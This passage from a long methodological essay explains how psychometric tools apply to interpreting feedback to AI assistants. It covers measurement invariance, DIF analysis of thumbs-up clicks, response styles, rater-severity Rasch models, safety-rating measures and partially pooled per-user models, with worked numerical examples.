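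| Questionnaire | CFI change, loadings made equal | CFI change, intercepts made equal | RMSEA change, intercepts made equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking | −0.005 | −0.051 | +0.015 |
| Use of AI tools | −0.007 | −0.029 | +0.016 |
| Weak monitoring of one's own thinking | 0.000 | −0.061 | +0.052 |
| Unwillingness to check claims | 0.000 | −0.023 | +0.028 |

All four questionnaires showed metric invariance, but none showed scalar invariance. The Turkish-speaking students averaged 3.54 out of 5 for critical thinking and the English-speaking students 3.93. The gap is far too large to be chance, but Kırcaburun does not treat it as a real difference in critical thinking, because students with the same disposition may give different answers in the two samples. The study does draw conclusions about relationships within each sample, and in both, students who used AI tools more tended to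 report less critical thinking.

It is unclear why scalar invariance failed. The Turkish-speaking students were education undergraduates who averaged 20 years old and filled in paper forms in class. The English-speaking students averaged 28 and were paid to answer online. The groups differed in language, age, field of study and setting, and an invariance test can't separate the effects of these differences.

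Other scales have passed the test. In *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences*, Joshanloo (2022) tested a five-item life-satisfaction scale on 5,369 people in the Netherlands, grouping them by gender, age, education, national background, and how difficult and how clear they found the survey. CFI never fell by more than 0.006. People who found the survey difficult averaged 4.86 out of 7, compared with 5.15 for the others, and because the scale had passed, Joshanloo could treat such gaps as real. *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026) found that a media-literacy scale passed between the United States and Singapore, with a CFI change of 0.0079 at the scalar step.

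Even groups within one country can fail invariance tests. According to *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026), scalar invariance did not hold between Black and White respondents in any of four American surveys from 2008 and 2016. That study used likelihood-ratio tests, which are stricter than the CFI rule in large samples, so the choice of test may explain some of the contrast with the Singapore result.

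Researchers disagree about such choices. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) notes that some studies first drop countries where the model fits badly, while others test all countries together. The paper itself applies two sets of thresholds, one requiring a CFI of 0.90 and the other 0.95. Many researchers also accept partial invariance, where only two items per state need equal loadings and intercepts. CFI measures how well a model fits, so a cut-off on it is only an indirect guide to what the designer of an assistant needs to know, which is how wrong the inferred satisfaction would be.

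### The thumbs-up button

Factor models need several signals, but an assistant may have only one, such as a thumbs-up button. Psychometricians check single items by looking for differential item functioning (DIF), a difference between groups in responses to one item after the groups are matched on what is being measured. An overall difference between groups is not itself DIF. For example, if group B fails more exams because it has had worse teaching, the questions may still work equally well for everyone.

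Imagine two groups of 1,000 users. The assistant completes the task for 700 users in each group and fails for 300.

| | Group A, thumbs up | Group A, no click | Group B, thumbs up | Group B, no click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 420 | 280 | 210 | 490 |
| Task failed | 60 | 240 | 20 | 280 |

Among users whose task succeeded, 60% of group A and 30% of group B click "thumbs up". The odds of a click are 1.5 in group A (420 / 280) and 0.43 in group B (210 / 490), so the odds ratio is 3.5. It is also 3.5 among users whose task failed. The Mantel-Haenszel statistic combines the matched sets of users, known as strata, into one figure:

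α = Σ (clicks in A × non-clicks in B / n) / Σ (non-clicks in A × clicks in B / n)

Each sum runs over the strata, and n is the number of users in a stratum. Here the top is 147 + 28 = 175, the bottom is 42 + 8 = 50, and α is 3.5. Testing organizations usually convert this to a scale on which zero means no difference:

MH D-DIF = −2.35 × ln(α) = −2.35 × ln(3.5) ≈ −2.94

The minus sign means that the item favours group A. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) gives the usual interpretation of the absolute values: those below 1 are negligible, those from 1 to 1.5 are moderate, and those above 1.5 are large. At 1.5, if half of one group clicks, about 35% of the matched users in the other group do. The difference in the example is much larger.

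Now suppose a designer trains a reward model on the raw clicks. The assistant succeeds 70% of the time with both groups, but group A clicks in 48% of cases and group B in 23%, so the model will rate the assistant's answers to group B as less than half as good. The error becomes obvious if the designer uses a population-level model to estimate success rates from clicks. Across both groups, users click 45% of the time after a success and 13% after a failure, so the designer would estimate that the assistant succeeds 31% of the time with group B and more than 100% of the time with group A.

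Training on the clicks would also distort the assistant's behaviour. A success raises the chance of a click by 40 percentage points in group A and by 23 in group B. If everybody must get the same style of answer, a style that gains one success in group A and loses 1.7 in group B still brings in more clicks.

A related problem appears in real reward models. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, used eight reward models to score 2,000 paper abstracts from each of eight academic fields. For every model, average scores differed significantly between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields. Song and colleagues assumed that the abstracts were equally good instead of matching them on quality, as a DIF analysis would. The score differences could therefore reflect real differences in quality, although the assumption is reasonable for abstracts by expert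 authors.

The Mantel-Haenszel statistic works best when the difference between groups runs in the same direction in every stratum, which psychometricians call uniform DIF. Suppose that 30% of group B now click after a failure as well, out of politeness. Their clicks no longer carry any information about success, which is worse for the designer than before. But the statistic shrinks from −2.94 to −1.80, because group B now clicks more than group A after failures and less after successes, and the two differences partly cancel. Logistic regression can detect this non-uniform DIF:

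log odds of a click = b₀ + b₁ × state + b₂ × group + b₃ × state × group

A non-zero b₂ alone means uniform DIF. A non-zero b₃ means the state affects clicking more in one group than in the other. Measuring the size of the effect is harder. For one common measure, Cichrová and colleagues report that an early proposal set the cut-off for a "large" effect at 0.26 and a later one set it at 0.07. They also found in simulations that some popular measures classify the same items inconsistently, and they propose revised cut-offs.

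### The three levels applied to goal inference

The levels of invariance have rough counterparts in goal inference.

| Level | What must be true of two groups of users | What a designer could then learn |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same actions reflect the same goal or state | Which signals are worth recording in both groups |
| Metric | A given change in satisfaction changes behaviour equally | Whether an update helped one group more than the other |
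| Scalar | Equally satisfied users behave alike on average | Which group is more satisfied |

The factor model is only an analogy for inferring goals from actions. It treats the state as a position on a scale, while a goal is often one of several separate options, and the best action for it depends on the situation. Scalar invariance also concerns average responses, whereas Bayes' rule uses the probability of each response. An assistant that applies one human model to every group therefore needs Meredith's full condition, P(actions | goal, group) = P(actions | goal), which lets groups have different priors over goals while sharing one likelihood.

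The analogy also suggests that comparisons are safer than single ratings. If one group's hidden rewards are all lower by the same amount, the difference cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula when an annotator chooses between two responses, because both rewards shift together. A difference in loadings remains, so a group whose choices depend only weakly on quality will seem almost indifferent between a good answer and a bad one.

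### Matching users and finding enough of them

The thumbs-up example is easy because the designer knows whether each task succeeded. Examiners usually have no such independent check, so they match people on their total score. For an assistant, the equivalent total would count all positive signals, such as clicks, kept sentences and return visits. If users in group B give fewer of all these signals than equally satisfied users in group A, a group B user with the same total as a group A user is probably more satisfied. Matching on the total then hides the difference the designer is looking for.

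Even a known outcome can be the wrong variable to match groups on. Group B may click less after successful tasks because the assistant was rude to them. The lower rate would then reflect a complaint, and correcting for it would remove useful feedback. Cichrová and colleagues make a similar point about exams, where an item with differential item functioning (DIF) may be worth keeping if the second ability it measures is one the test is meant to assess.

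Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, show that the differences found between groups can depend heavily on how the groups are matched. They treated language models as test-takers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. After matching 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models on overall refusal, they found 13 requests on which the two developers' models still behaved differently. When they matched the models separately on direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, only one of the 13 differences remained. The others may have come from combining different abilities into one score. But each narrower score is built from the same requests being tested, so matching on it may also have hidden real differences between the developers.

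These methods also need large, labelled groups. If about half of users click, a designer needs roughly 350 matched users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the threshold of "moderate" DIF. If one user in twenty is a retyper, the designer would need about 7,000 users to have 350 retypers, and would still have to know which users they were.

Combining labels also makes groups harder to compare, because the number of groups multiplies. In *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, Cintron, Matthay and McCoach (2023) point out that four categories of race, two of gender, three of education and two of economic advantage give 48 groups. With so many groups, some differences will appear by chance, and the usual cut-off for the comparative fit index (CFI) may be too strict.

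One response is to test for approximate invariance, which allows each loading and intercept to differ slightly across groups instead of requiring them to be identical. The differences are centred on zero, with a variance of, for example, 0.01 or 0.05. Zercher and colleagues tried both approaches on three survey questions about universalism, the value of caring for all people and for nature. Their data covered 173,071 people in 15 countries and six survey rounds, making 90 groups. The exact test justified comparing the averages of 37 groups, and the approximate test justified comparing 73. The data were the same, so the gain depends entirely on the claim that differences of this size do not harm the comparison. Simulations support that claim for small differences.

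The alignment method is another response. It starts from the configural model, in which every group has its own loadings and intercepts. It then looks for the group averages and spreads that make those loadings and intercepts as similar as possible, and researchers count how many still differ. Simulations suggest that comparisons of averages are trustworthy if fewer than about 25% do. Cintron and colleagues applied the method to an eight-item depression questionnaire answered by 30,215 American adults in 16 groups. After alignment, 6 of the 128 intercepts and 31 of the 128 loadings still differed. The questionnaire passed, but only narrowly on the loadings, 24% of which differed. The study also had to give up a finer division by ethnicity because some groups would have been too small.

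### What a passed test leaves open about one user

Suppose that one in twenty English speakers and one in twenty French speakers are retypers. Satisfied users then delete 10% of suggestions in both languages, so deletions pass a test of invariance between the languages, but the assistant still misreads every retyper. Meredith's condition concerns the distribution of responses in a group, and a group can contain very different people. A pattern found across people also need not hold within one person over time.

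Person-fit statistics are a partial answer. They measure how surprising one person's record is, given the state that the model infers for that person. A common one starts from the log-probability of the record:

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

x is 1 if the person took an action and 0 if not, and P is the model's probability of that action. l_z is l minus its expected value, divided by its standard deviation. About 5% of people whom the model describes correctly should have an l_z below about −1.64, though this is inexact for short records.

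The assistant cannot identify a retyper from deletions alone. A satisfied retyper who deletes seven suggestions out of ten looks like an ordinary dissatisfied user, with an l_z of −0.79. Person-fit statistics detect conflicts between signals, so the assistant needs a second signal, such as whether the user returns the next day. Suppose satisfied users return with probability 0.9 and dissatisfied users with probability 0.4, and the retyper returns on nine days out of ten. The two signals together still favour dissatisfaction, by about 93 to 1. But l_z is now −1.83 if the user is dissatisfied and −4.47 if the user is satisfied, so the record fits neither description well.

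That warning is useful because the odds alone suggest near-certainty, but it doesn't explain what is wrong. An unhappy employee whose company requires them to use the assistant could leave the same record. With a 5% cut-off, an assistant with a million ordinary users would also flag about 50,000 of them. A flag is a reason to rely less on the inference for that user.

### Uses with AI data so far

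Most applications to AI treat language models, rather than their users, as the test-takers. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied how 61 configurations of language models responded to harmful requests in ten languages. A raw failure rate combines several causes, which their statistical model separates. It estimates how safe each configuration is, how hard each request and each language is in general, and DIF, which is how much harder a particular request is in a particular language than the other factors predict. Requests involving physical harm, such as theft and weapons, often had high DIF, while translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation.

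Other studies compare people with language models that imitate them. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) treats real and simulated respondents as two groups and tests them for invariance with the usual cut-offs. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave simulated respondents a questionnaire in Lithuanian and in English. Their answers in the two languages correlated at 0.889 but differed by an average of 0.26 points per item. A full invariance test across languages was impossible because the human respondents had answered only in Lithuanian.

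Much of the work on people who use or train assistants has been proposed but not yet done. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, recommend checking tests of AI skills for differential item functioning (DIF) by language background, field of work and earlier access to AI tools. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose DIF analysis for annotators' ratings but do not carry it out.

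Computer-based exams, which record what candidates do as well as what they answer, may be the closest model for an assistant's logs. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) describes condensing these records into a few behavioural features and adding them to the DIF analysis. If the features capture the habits unrelated to ability, candidates with equal ability and the same features should have the same chance of answering correctly, whatever their group. A writing assistant could record how often users retype a deleted sentence almost unchanged. That feature would identify many retypers without anyone labelling them, but the designer would have to think of retyping first.

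## Response styles and the correction of ratings

Designers who use rating scales can draw on survey research, which has already catalogued the common response styles. A response style is a person's stable way of using a scale, whatever they are rating. *Validity of Three IRT Models* (Zhang and Wang, 2020) lists four main ones: tendencies to agree (acquiescence), to disagree (disacquiescence), to favour the ends of the scale (extreme) and to favour the middle (midpoint). A user who gives five stars to anything adequate and one star to everything else has an extreme style.

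### Stability, culture, age and education

Correcting for a person's response style is only worthwhile if the style is stable over time. Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2010), in *The Stability of Individual Response Styles*, gave the same people two online questionnaires a year apart, with no questions in common, and found that the styles had an important stable component. *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* (2016) used a German panel study and attributed between 49% and 59% of the variation in people's style at any one time to a lasting trait. A correction based on a user's past ratings should therefore still help years later, but it will miss a good deal of the variation in their style from one occasion to another.

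Response styles also depend partly on the setting. The review *Response Styles in Survey Research*, by Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, reports that people agree more and choose extremes more often over the telephone than on paper or online. People who answer in a second language agree less, choose extremes less often and use the midpoint more. An assistant with an English-only rating form may therefore collect ratings closer to the midpoint from non-native speakers, whatever they think of the assistant.

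Response styles also vary with culture. *Response Styles In Rating Scales* compared consumers in six European countries and found more acquiescence and more extreme answers around the Mediterranean than in the north-west. The ratings also disagreed with national consumer statistics and with people's reports of their own behaviour, which suggests that the gap was at least partly due to response style. The studies of age that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas review disagree about whether extreme answers become more common with age, become less common, or have no link to it. One study found more extreme answers among both the young and the old than among the middle-aged, so the conflict may come from the ages each study included.

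The link with education is more consistent, with most studies finding stronger styles among less educated people. He and van de Vijver (2016), in *Response styles in factual items*, analysed answers from 152,514 adults in 22 countries to factual questions, such as how often they used a particular skill, on a scale from "never" to "every day". They combined the styles into a single dimension running from moderate to amplified answers, which correlated at −0.27 with education and at 0.01 with age. They conclude that styles affect answers even to factual questions. But many of the questions concerned skills used at work and in daily life. Someone with little schooling may truthfully answer "never" repeatedly, so part of the correlation could reflect how people live.

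Even taken at face value, a correlation of −0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in style. Weijters and colleagues also found that demographics explained a small part of the stable component. A designer who corrects ratings by country or education will therefore leave most differences in style untouched, because correcting them requires an estimate of each person's style.

### How a style imitates an opinion

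Response styles usually explain a modest share of the variation in ratings. Tempelaar, Rienties and Nguyen (2020), in *Subjective data, objective data and the role of bias in predictive modelling*, note that even extreme responding, which had the largest effects in earlier research, never explained more than 10%. Even a share this small can mislead, because a style affects everything a person rates. If two questionnaires measure unrelated things but each owes a tenth of its variation to the same style, the style alone produces a correlation of 0.1 between them.

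The effect is sometimes much larger. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite *Response styles in marketing research*, in which Baumgartner and Steenkamp surveyed consumers in 11 countries. Consumers who cared more about their health also seemed more ethnocentric, but correcting for response styles reduced the correlation from 0.28 to 0.02. A drop of that size implies that response styles produced roughly a quarter of the variation in those two scales. The correlation between caring about health and caring about quality, which has a more plausible explanation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

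A response style can also change who appears to score higher on a trait. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* estimated extreme and neutral responding from people's ratings of 30 invented characters. Correcting for these styles changed the countries' ranking on conscientiousness.

Response styles also distort the invariance tests described earlier. Liu, Harbaugh and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles*, simulated two groups of 3,000 students answering four questions about their mathematical ability on a four-point scale. The questions worked identically in both groups. The researchers gave some students in one group an extreme style, which turned answers of 1, 2, 4, 3 into 1, 1, 4, 4. Some students in the other group avoided the ends of the scale, so the same answers became 2, 2, 3, 3. When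 a fifth of each group had such a style, the chi-square test rejected scalar invariance in 74% of the simulated datasets. At 30%, it did so in all of them. These proportions are plausible. In the real survey behind the simulation, 20% of American students used only the end points, and more than 10% of students in Hong Kong used only the middle ones.

Equally confident students did respond differently, so in a sense the test is right. But they differed in how they used the scale, so rewriting the questions would not have helped. The comparative fit index (CFI), which many researchers prefer to the chi-square test, averaged 0.99 or higher in every condition. A designer who relied on it would have missed the difference and gone on to compare the groups' averages.

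### Two users and three replies

When users rate the same replies from an assistant on a five-point scale, the simplest correction for differences in response style is to standardize within each person, by subtracting the user's mean from each rating and dividing the result by the user's standard deviation.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.67 | 1.89 |
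| Second user | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 | 0.47 |
| Either user, standardized | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 | 0 | 1 |

The two users have the same mean but very different spreads, and standardizing makes their scores identical. If they agree about the replies and differ only in style, this is what the designer wants, because the second user's 3 and the first user's 1 expressed the same dislike.

But the second user may have found the third reply only slightly worse than the others and rated it accurately. In that case, standardizing turns a slight difference into a strong dislike. An assistant trained on the standardized ratings would avoid a reply that this user found acceptable as strongly as one that the first user found terrible. The six ratings are not enough to tell whether the second user's dislike was strong or slight.

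Subtracting the mean can discard real differences between users, just as dividing by the spread can. A third user, for whom the assistant works badly, might give 2, 2, 1. Their standardized scores are again 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, because any three ratings with two equal and the third lower give these scores. Subtracting the mean removes both the user's severity as a rater and the evidence that the assistant works badly for them. With more ratings per user, standardizing preserves more of the pattern, but it still assumes that all users are equally satisfied on average and that each user's satisfaction varies by the same amount.

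The spread of a person's ratings can carry information. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* found that people with more emotional intelligence gave more extreme ratings to answers that were clearly right or clearly wrong. The proportion of extreme ratings, a common measure of style, therefore partly measured ability. An experienced programmer who gives 1 to code with a security hole and 5 to code without one may look like someone with an extreme style, and shrinking those ratings would discard some of the designer's best evidence.

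### Balanced items, style parameters and comparisons

Balanced questionnaires correct for acquiescence by asking about the same thing in opposite directions. Suppose a user's opinion is neutral, 3 out of 5, but they add a point whenever they are asked to agree with a statement. They give 4 to "the reply was helpful" and 4 to "the reply was unhelpful". Reversing the second answer turns it into 2, so the average is 3, which matches their opinion. The method does not correct for extreme responding. A mildly pleased user with an extreme style gives 5 and 1, which still averages 5 after the second answer is reversed. The method also doubles the number of questions, which is a problem because most users of an assistant don't answer any.

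Changing the rating form helps a little. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report research in which labelling every point on a scale, instead of only the ends, reduced extreme answers but increased the tendency to agree.

Item response models estimate a person's style and opinion together. The multidimensional nominal response model, one of three that Zhang and Wang compared, can be written for a five-point scale as

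P(rating k) ∝ exp(k × opinion + e × [k is 1 or 5] + m × [k is 3] + b_k)

Here e is the strength of the person's extreme style, m is the strength of their midpoint style, and b_k sets how common rating k is on that question. Each square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. With an opinion of 0.5 and every other term at zero, the average rating is 3.9. If e is 1.5, the average rises to 4.3 although the opinion hasn't changed. For someone with an opinion of −0.5, the same style lowers the average from 2.1 to 1.7.

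The other two models make different assumptions. A mixed partial credit model sorts people into classes with different styles and treats everyone in a class alike. An item response tree splits each answer into successive decisions about whether to choose the midpoint, whether to agree, and whether to be extreme.

Zhang and Wang tested all three models on 7,570 students at German universities, who had answered nine questions about their confidence as learners. Sixty unrelated questions from the same survey provided an independent measure of each student's response style. Without a correction, confidence correlated at 0.17 with extreme responding. Each of the three models brought that correlation close to zero. The correlation between confidence and grades fell only slightly, from 0.56 to between 0.53 and 0.55, so the models removed the effect of response style while keeping most of the information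 about confidence.

Midpoint responding was harder to measure. In the tree model, the estimated midpoint style correlated at −0.34 with grades, compared with −0.11 for the independent measure, so the estimate probably included some lack of confidence as well as style. Researchers also disagree about whether extreme and midpoint styles are opposite ends of one dimension, as He and van de Vijver treat them, or two separate ones. Schoenmakers, Bolsinova and Tijmstra (2025), in *Distinguishing between models for extreme and midpoint response styles*, note that this choice affects both the detection of styles and the correction of ratings. The method also needs several answers from each person, so it can't separate style from opinion for a user who leaves one rating a month.

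Pairwise comparison avoids the rating scale. Both users in the example would choose either of the first two replies over the third. But the method loses the strength of the preference, because the first user's four-point gap and the second user's one-point gap become the same choice.

The Bradley-Terry formula recovers some of the strength of people's preferences from how often they choose each reply. If 65% of choices favour reply 1 over reply 3, the formula gives a difference in reward of ln(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62. But each annotator usually judges a pair once, so the 65% comes from many people. The formula gives the same number whether everyone mildly prefers reply 1 or 65% love it and 35% hate it.

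### Rater severity and Rasch models

Many-facet Rasch models put raters, questions and the things people rate on a common scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply one to ratings of hateful comments:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

The left side is the log-odds that a rater chooses category k over the category just below it. θ_n is how hateful comment n is, δ_i is how much hatefulness question i requires for a higher rating, α_j is rater j's severity, or reluctance to call something hateful, and τ_k is the threshold for category k. If one rater has a 50% chance of choosing the higher of two neighbouring categories, a rater who is one unit more severe has a 27% chance.

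This corrects for generous and strict raters, but it doesn't distinguish between the two users above. They rated the same replies and gave the same total, 11, so the model assigns them equal severity. The model must also give each rater separate thresholds to represent the difference in the spread of their ratings.

In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had veterinary students and practitioners rate how much harm a claim in an AI-generated answer could do if it were wrong. Three people rated each of 4,068 claims from 1 to 5. Agreement was only 0.467 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The thresholds fitted for each rater differed substantially but were almost all in the right order, so Kartáč and colleagues conclude that the raters used the scale differently and were not simply inconsistent. To combine the ratings, they averaged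 the raters' thresholds and calculated the score that a rater with those average thresholds would give.

Orderly thresholds show that a rater gives higher scores to more harmful claims, but not that two raters agree about which claims are more harmful. If one vet worries most about drug doses and another about missed diagnoses, a model with a single dimension of harm has no term for that difference and treats their disagreement as noise.

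Sachdeva and Boudol, by contrast, found that the raters agreed but the scale malfunctioned. Their raters were nine language models, which they compared with the 11,143 people who had annotated the original collection of comments. The models' ratings agreed well on whether comments called for violence, with an alpha of 0.758, but the thresholds for that question were out of order, so the five answers did not work as five successive steps. High agreement therefore does not prove that people or models are using a scale as its designer intended.

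All nine language models were less severe than the median person, so they called comments hateful more readily. But one severity figure per model was not enough, because 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question needed a significant further correction, as did 82 of the 126 combinations of model and targeted group. Reversing the order of the questions also made four models significantly more reluctant to give a higher rating. If people's severity varies as much with the subject, a correction learned from a user's ratings of poems may not suit their ratings of code.

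Individual baselines can also change what researchers conclude about groups. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed two collections of ratings of offensive or hateful text with a regression that gave every annotator a baseline, much like a severity. No characteristic of the annotators, such as age, gender or education, had a clear effect of its own in either collection, but some combinations did. In one collection, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. In the terms used earlier, once individuals had their own intercepts, the groups' intercepts were hard to tell apart, but a loading differed.

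All these models can separate a severe rater from a bad reply only when several people rate the same reply, or at least overlapping sets of replies, but users of an assistant mostly rate answers to their own requests. A user with a low average may be strict or may be getting poor answers, and a Rasch model cannot distinguish these cases without shared replies or some other link.

### Ordering and discrimination in safety ratings

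*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) argues against putting all raters on one scale, because an item response model treats the views of a group that sees harm differently as misfit or residual error. The paper instead allows each rater a separate perception of severity and measures how well the rater's scores track a chosen reference, such as experts' judgements of "safe" or "unsafe".

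They separate two abilities, discrimination and ordering. Discrimination is how well a rater's scores distinguish unsafe items from safe ones. They measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Ordering is whether each step up the scale means a higher chance that the item is unsafe. To measure it, they compare the proportion of unsafe items at each score with the highest proportion at any lower score, add up the gains, subtract any reversals and divide by the largest possible total.

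This example shows how far the two can diverge. Two raters each score 200 items from 0 to 4. Each rater gives 100 items a 0 and uses each of the other four scores for 25 items.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Discrimination | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater X, share unsafe at each score | 5% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Rater Y, share unsafe at each score | 5% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.83 |

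Rater X notices most problems, but the difference between a 1 and a 4 from X means nothing. A designer could safely reduce X's scores to "fine" and "not fine", but doing the same to rater Y's scores would lose information.

Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to two public datasets. The first contains ratings of AI-generated images by people recruited from five ethnic groups, three age groups and both genders, along with yes-or-no judgements by experts who followed written guidelines. Compared with the experts, Latinx and East Asian groups scored lowest on ordering but discriminated about as well as the other groups. Compared with the rest of the crowd, Black groups scored lowest on both measures. The two analyses used the same ratings from Black raters and differed only in the reference. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the expert guidelines may have covered harms to historically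 marginalized groups better than the crowd's collective judgement did.

The second dataset contains 107,620 online comments that people rated for toxicity. It has no expert ratings to use as a reference, so Mishra and colleagues compared each group's ratings with those of the rest of the crowd. Groups for whom religion was important and LGBTQ+ groups had lower ordering scores. Raters aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores, perhaps because they knew the slang of the websites the comments came from.

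A low score in this system can mean that a group uses the scale differently, sees harm differently, or misses something. The measures don't distinguish between these explanations, and Mishra and colleagues advise designers to inspect the disputed items rather than exclude low-scoring groups. They also suggest picking the most responsive raters from every group when the aim is to improve training based on guidelines. That advice is hard to reconcile with their objection to a common scale, because the most responsive raters are those who agree best with the reference. Selecting them from every group could still leave out the views that set some groups apart.

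### From ratings to clicks, edits, politeness and silence

An assistant mostly observes behaviour other than ratings, and Tempelaar and colleagues provide some evidence on whether response styles carry over to such behaviour. They studied 1,080 first-year students at a Dutch university, who filled in several questionnaires and practised mathematics and statistics online. Response styles explained a modest to substantial part of the questionnaire results and some of the variation in course performance. Only the records of the learning process, such as clicks, attempts and time spent, were independent of response styles.

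This suggests that a designer cannot use the way people fill in surveys to interpret their clicks. Clicks may still reflect habits, such as always asking for a hint before trying an exercise, but a student's questionnaire style would not reveal them. A thumbs-up, unlike a click in a course, expresses a judgment, so thumbs may behave more like ratings.

For edits, politeness and silence, the argument is largely by analogy. Thanking the assistant for every reply resembles acquiescence, and thanks given every time carry no information. Heavy editing resembles severity. A designer could compare each edit with the user's usual amount of editing, but that has the same flaw as subtracting a mean, because a user who rewrites everything out of dissatisfaction would look normal.

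A user's response style could greatly affect how much an assistant can infer from silence. Suppose a vocal user complains about 60% of the replies that dissatisfy them and 1% of the rest. If the assistant starts with a 0.5 probability that this user is dissatisfied with a reply, silence lowers it to 0.29. A quiet user who complains about 2% of bad replies and 0.1% of good ones is almost always silent, so silence lowers the probability only to 0.495. An assistant that applied the vocal user's complaint rates to everyone would conclude that the users who complain least are the most satisfied.

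Survey researchers established that response styles were real by measuring the same people twice with different questions. A comparable test for an assistant would match users on how well it did for them, then check whether those who rarely complain about one kind of task also rarely complain about another. Without the matching, users could rarely complain about either kind simply because the assistant keeps doing well.

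## The case for a separate model of each user

Correcting for response styles requires an estimate for each person, and supporters of separate user models extend this to everything an assistant infers. If one user deletes suggestions in order to retype them and another deletes only what they dislike, the assistant should learn each user's deletion rate as well as their preferences. It would start with the population-level model and gradually replace it with the user's own record. Such a profile reduces privacy and makes flattery and manipulation easier, but its supporters argue that it is the only way to stop misreading users like the one who retypes suggestions.

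A new user has hardly any record, though. If they deleted the first two suggestions, an assistant that relied on their record alone would predict that they will delete every suggestion.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling estimates each person's parameters as a compromise between that person's data and the population average. Suppose satisfied users delete 10% of suggestions on average. A designer can express this as a Beta(1, 9) distribution, which describes a belief about an unknown rate. It has the same effect as having already watched this user receive ten suggestions and delete one. Suppose also that the designer knows the user was satisfied in every case recorded so far, which is a large assumption, because an assistant can rarely check. After k deletions in n such cases, the estimated rate is

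(1 + k) / (10 + n)

For a retyper whose true deletion rate is 0.7, this gives an estimate of 8/20, or 0.40, after 7 deletions in 10 suggestions. After 70 deletions in 100, it gives 71/110, or 0.645.

Suppose the retyper deletes seven of the next ten suggestions, and this time the designer doesn't know whether they were satisfied. The population-level model put the probability of dissatisfaction at 0.99996. If the assistant treats its estimate of 0.40 from ten known cases as exact, the probability is 0.83, which is less overconfident but still leads to the wrong conclusion. The estimate of 0.645 from a hundred known cases corrects the conclusion, giving a probability of 0.45, close to the correct model's 0.43.

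After n known cases, the estimate misses the user's true rate by an average of 10/(n + 10) of the distance between that user and the population. To bring the error down to 0.05, the assistant needs no data on a user who deletes 15% of suggestions, ten known cases for one who deletes 20%, and 110 for the retyper. The users furthest from the average most need a separate model, but the assistant also needs the most data to estimate their rates accurately.

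A designer can shorten the wait with a wider prior. Beta(0.2, 1.8) also averages 10%, but it has the weight of only two imaginary suggestions instead of ten.

| Estimated deletion rate | Retyper, 7 of 10 deleted | Retyper, 70 of 100 deleted | Ordinary user, 3 of 10 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.40 | 0.645 | 0.20 |
| Beta(0.2, 1.8) | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| No pooling | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

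The last column shows the drawback of the wider prior. About 7% of satisfied users whose true deletion rate is 10% will delete three or more suggestions out of ten by chance, and a model with the wider prior misclassifies more of them as habitual deleters.

The right width for the prior depends on how much people differ, which a designer can estimate from other users' records. Under Beta(1, 9), only about one satisfied user in 50,000 deletes 70% or more. If one user in twenty is a retyper, that prior is much too narrow, and a Beta distribution with the right spread would carry only as much weight as about four suggestions. A prior with a separate peak for retypers would do better, because seven deletions in ten known cases would make it almost certain that the user was a retyper. But like the mixture described earlier, such a prior helps only with habits the designer already knows about.

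### Inferring biases and memory limits during a task

A deletion rate is a single number, but many habits take more describing, and an assistant may have to work them out while it is already helping. De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, do this by applying Bayes' rule to the goal and the bias together:

P(goal, bias | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, bias) × P(goal) × P(bias)

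Their assistant mainly gives advice. In its human model, a person first picks the best action they can think of, with Boltzmann noise, and then switches to the suggested action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β (Q(suggested) − Q(own choice))))

The assistant keeps a large set of guesses, each pairing a possible goal with a possible bias, and gives more weight to the guesses that best predicted what the person did. When it plans its next advice, it also considers how much the person's reaction would reveal.

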